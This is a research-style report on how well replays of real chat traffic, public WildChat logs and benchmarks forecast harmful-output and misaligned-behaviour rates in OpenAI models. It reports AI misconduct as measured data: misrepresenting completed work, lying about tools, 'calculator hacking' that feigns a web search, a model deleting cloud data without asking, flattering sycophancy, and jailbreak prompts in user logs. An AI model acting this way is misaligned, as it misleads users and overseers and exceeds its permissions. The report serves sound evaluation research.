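To predict whether a harm rate will rise or fall, the researchers compare a replay with the new model to a replay with the old one. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains that this removes distortions that the replay pipeline introduces into both. For harassment, the forecast of 38.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 was far below the actual 70.4, but it was above the 27.5 in GPT-5's replay, so the researchers correctly predicted an increase.

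In the nine categories that the benchmark also covers, replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the benchmark. For the 13 changes of at least 1.5×, the replays were right 12 times and the benchmark 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the benchmark 9, so neither was much better than chance.

Three of the replay's extra successes were in extremism, where the benchmark's scores tied at zero failures. The replay rates there were tiny, going from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 at the first upgrade, from 1.9 to 1.3 at the second and from 0.8 to 1.3 at the third. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, these figures come from between one and three extremist replies, and all three correct predictions depend on a difference of a single reply. Without extremism, the replays were right in 17 of 24 cases and the benchmark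 in 16. On the larger changes, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7. The replay still did better, but by a much smaller margin than 12 against 7.

The replays predicted the wrong direction of change at all three upgrades for sexual content, the most common kind of disallowed content in GPT-5.4's traffic. They predicted a rise followed by two falls, but the production rate fell and then rose twice. The only large change whose direction the replays got wrong came with the GPT-5.2 upgrade, when the replay rate dropped from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the production rate climbed from 53.0 to 88.7.

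Williams and colleagues do not report how often a large change in a pre-release replay turns out to be right, but it can be worked out from their results table. Replays predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. The benchmark's failure rate moved by at least that much in 17 cases, and the direction was right in 13. The two methods are close on this measure, and the sample is too small to show which is more accurate.

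### The registered predictions and their revisions

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and tests before they see the data, so that they cannot adjust either to fit the results. The team hypothesised that replays would be more accurate than the "no change" forecast and, separately, more accurate than the benchmark estimates. A third hypothesis concerned new kinds of misbehaviour.

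The first filing is dated March 6, 2026. The researchers say this was before GPT-5.4's release, but two dates suggest the model was released on March 5. The system card is dated March 5, and the measurement window, due to open seven days after deployment, opened on March 12. The one-day difference matters little because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

After the release, the team made the replay environment more realistic and reran the forecasts. It filed the new numbers on April 20 without changing the categories, measurement window, hypotheses or tests. The team had still not seen the outcomes, so these forecasts were blind, but they were not made entirely before release. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the amendment.

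After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found the error in the benchmark estimates mentioned earlier and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The copying error made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting both errors weakened the replay's results.

| Forecasts | Replay closer than "no change" | p-value | Replay closer than benchmark | p-value |
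|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from an exact sign-flip test. If two forecasting methods were equally good, the difference between their scores in any category would be equally likely to favour either method. The test therefore tries every combination of signs for these differences and counts those that favour the replay at least as much as the real result. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 meet this condition, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

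Williams and colleagues say that this p-value, though below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, should not count as confirmatory. The threshold limits false positives only if researchers fix the whole analysis before they see the data, and this team corrected theirs afterwards. The corrections made their own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of tuning the result. In the March forecasts, which are the closest to a true pre-release test, the replay did better than the benchmark in seven of nine categories, but the difference was not significant.

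### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed or because the replay environment differs from the live product. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A perfect replay of this kind would reproduce the production rate, apart from chance. The forecast's error then splits into two ratios:

forecast / actual = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual)

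The ratio of the forecast to the same-model replay measures the effect of changed conversations, because only the conversations differ between the two. The ratio of the same-model replay to the actual rate measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel, so if changed conversations halve the forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast will match the actual rate.

The environment caused the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. They consider this encouraging because engineers can improve an environment but can't stop users from changing. They suspect the main problem was that the replays generated text with different software from the live product, and they have since addressed this.

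The 21× error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. The replay forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2. The researchers write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated audit of a replay would have detected it before release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the third registered hypothesis, where the detection threshold was set at about 3 per 100,000. The hypothesis depends on the assumption that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in some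 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call this evidence limited.

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. A web search returns different results a month later, and an unreleased model should not edit real files. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that failing tools and other unexpected events make models more likely to reason about being tested, and that this is why such reasoning is slightly less common in replays than in real traffic.

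To simulate coding agents' sessions, OpenAI has a second model generate the tools' responses. It tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using a judge to compare real and simulated sessions. When the second model had no extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5% when the model had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the sessions apart. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%. These results come from OpenAI's internal coding work, so they are weak evidence about harmful replies in ChatGPT.

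Changes in conversations caused smaller errors for GPT-5.4, but they can matter for a single category. In the forecast made from GPT-5.1's conversations, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content 37.8 times per 100,000. In the later comparison with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2's replay rate was 100.3 per 100,000. The higher rate appears to come from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own users' conversations. If so, GPT-5.2 was 2.7 times as likely to produce sexual content on the later month's conversations as on the earlier month's, and the forecast did not capture the rise because it used the earlier ones.

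Production rates also drift while a single model is in service, often by more than they change between models, so a forecast depends on which weeks the replayed conversations come from. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from long periods, about three months in GPT-5's case, to cover seasonal variation. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Because of the drift, the "actual" rate for GPT-5.4 is also only an average over its second and third weeks in service, and a forecast that matched it could be wrong for later months.

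### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

The GPT-5.4 card was the first to include a replay forecast beside the Challenging Prompts scores. OpenAI called the forecast a pilot and used it mainly to check for large regressions. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected the live rate to be lower because other safeguards in ChatGPT also block harmful replies, but Williams and colleagues later measured a higher rate, 63.4 per 100,000. The card's figure was still closer than the 36.5 from the improved pipeline in April, so a more realistic environment did not improve every forecast.

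For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of turns would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards. It described the forecasting pipeline as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

The GPT-5.6 card covers only Sol, the largest of the three models in the family, and forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. That is less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 forecast, but OpenAI expects Sol to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 and does not list harassment among the significant changes. The drop must therefore come mostly from a change in how OpenAI measures harassment. Changes to the replay pipeline are also why the GPT-5.5 forecasts were not tested after release.

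thezvi makes a related complaint about the GPT-5.6 card as a whole, that changes in method leave many of its measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards. He would like OpenAI and Anthropic to run their detailed tests on each other's models, since a score on its own often leaves readers asking whether it is good.

The GPT-5.6 card does contain a better check on the replay environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found that the errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained that way. The card also reports no calculator hacking in Sol's replay. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that is weak reassurance unless the repairs to the environment fixed this fault.

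The replay and benchmark results for Sol differ, and production data could show which are more accurate. The replay forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while the Challenging Prompts score for sexual content is almost unchanged. The benchmark shows a sharp increase in gore, which is not among the replay's significant changes. Both point to an improvement on mental health, but the failure rate in tests with simulated users falls from 18.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for Sol, while the replay forecasts a fall of roughly 40%. The forecast of a rise in sexual content deserves less trust than the others because replay forecasts for that category were wrong at three upgrades in a row.

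OpenAI has compared one replay result for GPT-5.6 Sol with real use, but only in its own staff's coding work before the public release. In a replay of internal sessions, Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size.

OpenAI's August 2026 document on updates to GPT-5.6 lists only one disallowed-content evaluation for users in general, Challenging Prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI says that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production and from red-teaming. Because that comparison uses hard prompts, it does not measure how often Astra produces harmful output in ordinary use. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model's system card also reports a replay of more than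 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity flags as Sol.

### Rare harms and new uses

A replay can only find failures that its sample of conversations provokes. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million conversations, and one sighting would still give only a rough idea of the rate.

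In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare harmful outputs across many prompts by extrapolating from a small test. Most tests record whether a prompt produced a harmful answer. The researchers instead estimate the probability that it will, which can be tiny for a prompt that the model almost always refuses. The prompts with the highest probabilities account for most of the risk, and the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

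They used this method to forecast how often Claude models would help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are far less precise than the replay's, which had a median error of 1.5×, but they cover harms that a replay would probably miss. The method depends on ten data points and assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Conversations sampled from real traffic would fit that assumption better than prompts written for a test.

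New uses are a harder problem because old traffic doesn't contain them, however much of it is replayed. New connections to other software, world events, seasons and changes in which data users agree to share can also alter the mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Their forecasts all cover successive versions of one product over about eight months, and harm rates are easier to forecast by replay in that setting than for a model that people use in a new way.

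## Public WildChat conversations as a stand-in for private traffic

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with free chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether WildChat can take the place of private data. They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the same models' rates in production. Williams and colleagues report a similar test on three of the five models. In that test, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and the better of two models could be correctly identified from them 63.9% of the time.

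### Who wrote the conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the *WildChat* conversations by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. One passed users' messages to GPT-3.5 and the other to GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their conversations. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in roughly three-quarters of them.

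*WildChat*'s users were unrepresentative of ChatGPT's users. Zhao and colleagues think most had links to the IT community, and people also shared the chatbots' address on several Reddit forums. About a quarter of the users' IP addresses were in Russia or China. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing and 7% were about coding. *WildChat* also has clusters of unusual requests. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, identifies prompts for the image generator Midjourney, for example. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

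Harmful requests are also common in WildChat. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 6.05% of user turns and 5.18% of chatbot turns, and 88.5% of the toxic user turns were sexual. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who would avoid a service that requires registration. OpenAI's production sample probably underrepresents harmful requests because it leaves out Temporary Chats.

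A small number of people send many of the worst requests. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven most common jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At most 1,300 users, well under 1% of the total, sent them 9,845 times. One jailbreak for erotic writing came from 211 users, who sent it 3,903 times. Because of this clustering, a random sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations contains fewer independent harmful requests than its size suggests, and a few people can shift the rate in a category.

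WildChat is useful for forecasting because researchers can replay its conversations through a new model. Its recorded replies are of little use for judging later models. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, and models have changed much more since.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but some of its later activity does not look like ordinary chat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the period. It used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

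### How well the rates matched

Sheahan and Carroll tested o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. As in the private replays, a grader built on GPT-5 Thinking labelled each new reply. The 19 categories included 11 types of disallowed content and eight misaligned behaviours. The production rates came from at least 200,000 conversations per model.

The WildChat and production rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.91 in Williams and colleagues' replays of private conversations. The best-fit line had a slope of 1.2; a slope of 1 would mean that the two rates rise in proportion. The rates span four orders of magnitude, so, as with the private replays, much of the correlation probably comes from the difference between common and rare failures.

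Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of individual forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about 11. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, the production rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. A developer could use such a forecast to distinguish a frequent failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a model fails twice as often as its predecessor.

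Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 1.75× when replaying recent private conversations and 2.44× when replaying WildChat, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014).

The gap is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. WildChat failure rates are also already on the same scale as production rates, while scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts benchmark have to be converted using production data that outsiders don't have. Outsiders also can't forecast that the rate will stay the same as the previous model's, because they don't know that rate.

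### Which model does worse

Sheahan and Carroll compared the models' ranking by WildChat rate with their ranking by production rate in each of 18 categories. The mean rank correlation was 0.57. A permutation test, which compares this correlation with those from shuffled rankings, gave p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An average ρ of 0.57 is still only moderate agreement. If the WildChat ranking had the safest and third-safest of five models swapped and the other three in the right places, ρ would be 0.6, and three of the ten pairs of models would be in the wrong order. The average could also combine categories with near-perfect rankings and categories with no agreement at all, and Sheahan and Carroll do not give the separate values.

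Williams and colleagues' figure of 63.9% is WildChat's accuracy on pairs of models, where guessing would be right half the time (p = 0.0025). Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change in nine categories of disallowed content with 59% accuracy, and replays of private traffic did so with 74%. WildChat's figure lies between these but isn't strictly comparable, because it also includes misaligned behaviours. Williams and colleagues don't report WildChat's accuracy for the nine categories alone, so it is unclear whether an outsider with WildChat would predict better than a developer who relied on Challenging Prompts.

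Old WildChat prompts can also reveal some faults specific to a newer model, as long as those faults do not depend on kinds of requests that people made only later. The original WildChat chatbots did not engage in calculator hacking, the misuse of the web browser that began with GPT-5.1. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed the conversations through GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in ChatGPT.

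### Why the two sets of figures differ

Sheahan and Carroll report a larger average error for misaligned behaviours (3.6×) than Williams and colleagues do (2.5×). Sheahan and Carroll note that some numbers "may vary slightly" because they tested two additional models, o3 and GPT-5. The category lists also differ slightly. Sheahan and Carroll include biological risk, which is not among the 20 categories Williams and colleagues used for ChatGPT, and leave out sexual content involving minors and evaluation awareness.

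If the difference between 3.6× and 2.5× came entirely from the two added models, their average error would have to be about 5× or 6×, depending on how the researchers averaged. WildChat would then be a much poorer guide to o3 and GPT-5 than to the three later models. Neither publication explains why, and three or five models from one company are too few to show how much the error varies between models.

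### Tools and hidden reasoning

WildChat was least accurate for what Sheahan and Carroll call agentic misbehaviour, meaning faults involving tools and multi-step tasks. They put six categories in this group: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest.

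The 37× figure must come from a different kind of average than the 3.6× average error for the eight misaligned behaviours. The six categories are among those eight, and because an error can't be smaller than 1×, an average error 37 times as large as another would be at least 37×. The word "raw" suggests that the 37× comes from plain ratios, in which a few enormous misses can outweigh everything else. If so, WildChat failed completely on a few agentic forecasts, and the typical agentic forecast was much better than 37× implies. Forecasts in the six categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events.

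The likely reason is that few WildChat users gave a chatbot a long task with tools. Current users do so more often, and the faults in such tasks depend on what happens during them. The test probably understates the problem, because the production rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. WildChat would probably forecast failures in Codex less accurately, though how well it would do is unknown.

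Outside researchers face another disadvantage with misaligned behaviours. OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning when they judge whether, for example, it knew that a claim was false. Companies generally don't give outsiders this text. To find out how much it matters, the researchers graded the WildChat replies again without it:

| Average error for misaligned behaviours | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader does not |
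|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

On average, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only somewhat worse, and the difference in Williams and colleagues' data was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents something doubtful as certain. This makes sense because the doubt may appear only in the reasoning. The graders for disallowed content don't depend on the reasoning, so outsiders are at no disadvantage in forecasting that category.

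Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full safety stack, but a researcher outside OpenAI would normally have to use a company's API, where the filters and system prompt may differ from those in the chat product. Their test also did not cover this difference.

### Fifteen models from four companies

Anyone can download WildChat, so researchers can use it to compare companies that would not share their traffic. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Thinking then flagged any reply containing behaviour it judged misaligned, rather than applying OpenAI's categories. Each model's score was the share of its replies that were flagged.

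Sheahan and Carroll compared these scores with results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which generates synthetic multi-turn conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception, help with misuse or attempts to escape human oversight. The Petri scores came from a chart in a January 2026 post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. They used release dates to infer which models the chart's unlabelled points represented.

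Eleven models appeared in both sets. Their rank correlation (ρ) was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. Assuming there were no ties, the two rankings must differ only in that one model moved two places, because the squared rank differences add up to 6 and only two pairs are reversed.

Such close agreement is unexpected, since ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024 have little in common with scenarios designed to provoke deception. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high, in which case tests on ordinary conversations would reveal something about dangerous ones. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as hallucinating, complying too readily or following instructions poorly.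 Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would show little about how models behave in high-stakes situations.

Some details favour the more cautious explanation. WildChat can't measure rare, severe failures directly, because 10,000 prompts with no failures rule out only rates above about 30 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's production rates were below that level in seven of the eleven categories of disallowed content. The WildChat scores must therefore come mainly from common faults. The agreement could also come from a shared trend over time. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the two sets of scores followed similar trends by release date. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove much of this effect, as would scoring Petri's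 most severe scenarios separately.

Sheahan and Carroll also point out that their grader was an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models, with which it shares policies and training. The grading was blind to which company's model had written a reply, but the grader could still have rated replies like its own more favourably. Regrading with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models (ρ = 0.971, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed), but this check is weak because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, since a ranking that favoured OpenAI's models should have differed from an Anthropic audit on more than one model. That evidence does not cover the four models missing from Petri's results.

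The comparison is between two sets of test conversations, one real and one synthetic. It does not include production rates from Google or Anthropic, so it does not test WildChat against other companies' traffic. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat might predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of others, because the conversations came from people using earlier OpenAI models. They ask other companies to run the same check on their own data.

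### Independent comparisons on real prompts

No published study from outside OpenAI seems to rank the same models on both a harmful-prompt benchmark and an unfiltered sample of real chat logs. Such a study could use public data from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a million conversations with 25 models on the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, two public sites for trying out chatbots. The choice of log would matter, because Zhao and colleagues found that the Moderation API flagged 3.08% of user turns in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, about half the share in WildChat.

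Two independent studies come close to testing whether benchmark scores predict harmful-output rates on real traffic, but both used only harmful WildChat prompts. They can show whether a model that refuses harmful requests written by researchers also refuses those written by users. Because they left out the ordinary requests that make up most traffic, they can't show how often models produce harmful output overall.

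*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and on 254 harmful prompts from WildChat. Five were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the larger model's output. The sixth was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The models' ranking on WildChat was the exact reverse of their ranking on StrongREJECT (ρ = −1). QwQ-32B had the best StrongREJECT score, 0.04 on a scale where 1 is worst, but it fully complied with 50.4% of the WildChat prompts. The smallest distilled model had the worst StrongREJECT score, 0.62, and complied with only 18.8%.

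In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the same distilled models on StrongREJECT and 370 harmful WildChat prompts and found the opposite. Higher figures are worse in every column of the table.

| Distilled R1 model | StrongREJECT score, Zhang and colleagues | WildChat full compliance, Zhang and colleagues | StrongREJECT unsafe replies, Wang and colleagues | WildChat unsafe replies, Wang and colleagues |
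|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.62 | 18.8% | 81.8% | 47.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.44 | 34.8% | 63.9% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 0.36 | 44.4% | 40.9% | 31.6% |
| 14 billion | 0.30 | 47.8% | 31.6% | 22.4% |

Both studies found that larger models do better on StrongREJECT. On WildChat, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models do worse, while Wang and colleagues found that they do better. Either study alone would lead a reader to a confident conclusion about whether StrongREJECT predicts behaviour on real prompts, but the two conclusions conflict.

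The scoring probably explains part of the reversal. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a model refused each WildChat prompt, while Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to judge whether the reply was safe. A large model may answer a borderline request in a harmless way, which counts against it under the refusal measure but not under the safety measure. Zhang and colleagues also recorded refusals on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a suite written by researchers, and the larger distilled models again did worse, which supports this explanation. The reversal may therefore have less to do with real prompts than with the change in scoring.

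This can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model refused 78.2% of Zhang and colleagues' WildChat prompts but gave safe replies to only 52.7% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. A refusal is normally safe, so the prompts or the text that each study graded must also have differed. Zhang and colleagues also averaged several replies per prompt, while Wang and colleagues took each model's single most likely reply.

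Llama Guard may be more reliable than a simple count of refusals. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people label 272 replies from six reasoning models as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 88.2% of the replies, compared with 70.2% for searching for stock refusal phrases. However, Zhang and colleagues may have used a better method than phrase matching. The labelled replies were also all to StrongREJECT requests, so the result might not hold for WildChat prompts.

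Wang and colleagues' data does not consistently support the benchmark either. They also tested the Instruct versions of these models, which the developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, the models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters gave safe replies 92.3%, 95.5% and 99.0% of the time. On WildChat, the order reversed, at 76.8%, 75.1% and 71.6%. The same grader scored both sets, so a change in scoring can't explain the reversal. But the WildChat differences are only a few percentage points, and on 370 prompts they could be due to chance.

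Zhang and colleagues retrained the five distilled models on 15,000 examples of safe reasoning, after which all five scored a perfect 0.00 on StrongREJECT. On the WildChat prompts, the retrained models still fully complied with 6.6% to 31.8% of requests, and the larger models complied more often. Because all five had the best possible score, StrongREJECT could not show that one of them complied with harmful requests from real users almost five times as often as another.

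## Sycophancy and mental-health updates measured before and after release

Unlike the upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which changed many behaviours at once, some of OpenAI's ChatGPT updates were meant to reduce one kind of bad reply. For a few of these, OpenAI has published both a score on a fixed set of prompts (an "offline evaluation") and the change among real users (an "online measurement"). In GPT-5, sycophancy fell by about 64% offline and by 69% to 75% online. An October 2025 update cut benchmark failures on mental health and emotional reliance by 90% or more, while undesired replies in real traffic fell by an estimated 65% for mental health and 80% for emotional reliance.

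### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them against their own interest. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

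According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the A/B test.

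OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so there is no sycophancy score for this update to compare with what happened in traffic. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process.

The A/B test missed the sycophancy even though it used real users, because it measured whether they approved of the model. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings as a reward in the model's training, which it believes contributed to the problem. Training a model to win approval should also improve its results in a test that measures approval. Detecting the sycophancy would have required grading the replies for it.

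The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update first launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If he is right, a sycophancy test run without that message could have missed part of the problem.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives the results of an offline test on messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, scored 0.052. The proportional fall is

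1 − 0.052/0.145 = 64%

In early A/B tests on a random sample of replies, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paid users. A developer who applied the percentage drop from the offline evaluation to GPT-4o's production rate would have expected 36% of the sycophancy to remain, but 31% remained among free users and 25% among paid users. The forecast would have overestimated the remaining sycophancy by factors of 1.2 and 1.4, respectively.

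The A/B design makes this the best-controlled of OpenAI's comparisons for the large updates. If OpenAI assigned users at random, news events and seasonal changes in what people ask would affect both groups alike. But OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and published it on the day GPT-5 launched, so the figures do not show whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, error margins or absolute rates, so the gap between free and paid users could be noise. The two falls may also be in slightly different quantities, since the offline score could reflect how sycophantic the replies were on average, while prevalence is the share that were sycophantic at all.

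OpenAI also scored GPT-5's replies to production-like conversations for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. The fall in sycophancy in live traffic is evidence that the model learned more than how to answer the test prompts. It is weaker evidence that a person would find the replies less sycophantic, because OpenAI does not say what graded the live replies. If the same grader was used in training, any flattery it overlooked would be missing from both figures.

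### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on three areas: psychosis, mania and delusions; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, which it used to train and evaluate the model.

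Language models graded the offline tests, which contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The traffic figures are estimates of how often replies did not fully comply with the same taxonomies, compared with the August 15 release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more exact offline scores for mental health and emotional reliance.

The table shows these results alongside those for sycophancy. "Benchmark error" is the error of a forecast that assumes results on real traffic will improve by the same proportion as the offline result. The last column again gives the error of a "no change" forecast.

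| Behaviour | Offline result, before and after (lower is better) | Offline fall | Fall in traffic | Benchmark error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, free users | 0.145, 0.052 | 64% | 69% | 1.2× | 3.2× |
| Sycophancy, paid users | 0.145, 0.052 | 64% | 75% | 1.4× | 4.0× |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% | 1.1× | 2.9× |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7%, 7.4% | 90% | 65% | 3.4× | 2.9× |
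| Emotional reliance | 49.3%, 2.4% | 95% | about 80% | 4.1× | 5.0× |

Falls of 90% and 65% leave 10% and 35% of the original failures, a 3.5-fold difference. For psychosis, mania and delusions, assuming no change would have predicted the new rate better than the benchmark did. The benchmark also overestimated the improvement for users, both in this area and in emotional reliance.

The benchmark correctly predicted the direction of change in every row, but this was an easy test. OpenAI had trained the models to reduce these behaviours, so it had good reason to expect a fall. It was also more likely to publicise updates that worked.

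### Why the proportions differed

One likely reason is that the mental-health and emotional-reliance sets, like the rest of Challenging Prompts, consist of older models' failures, which makes older models look worse than their successors. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of sensitive conversations, independently of each other. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would fail 100% of the time and the second about 1%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI's sets are less extreme but biased in the same direction. The sycophancy test seems to have been closer to ordinary traffic, which may be why its proportional fall carried over better to real traffic.

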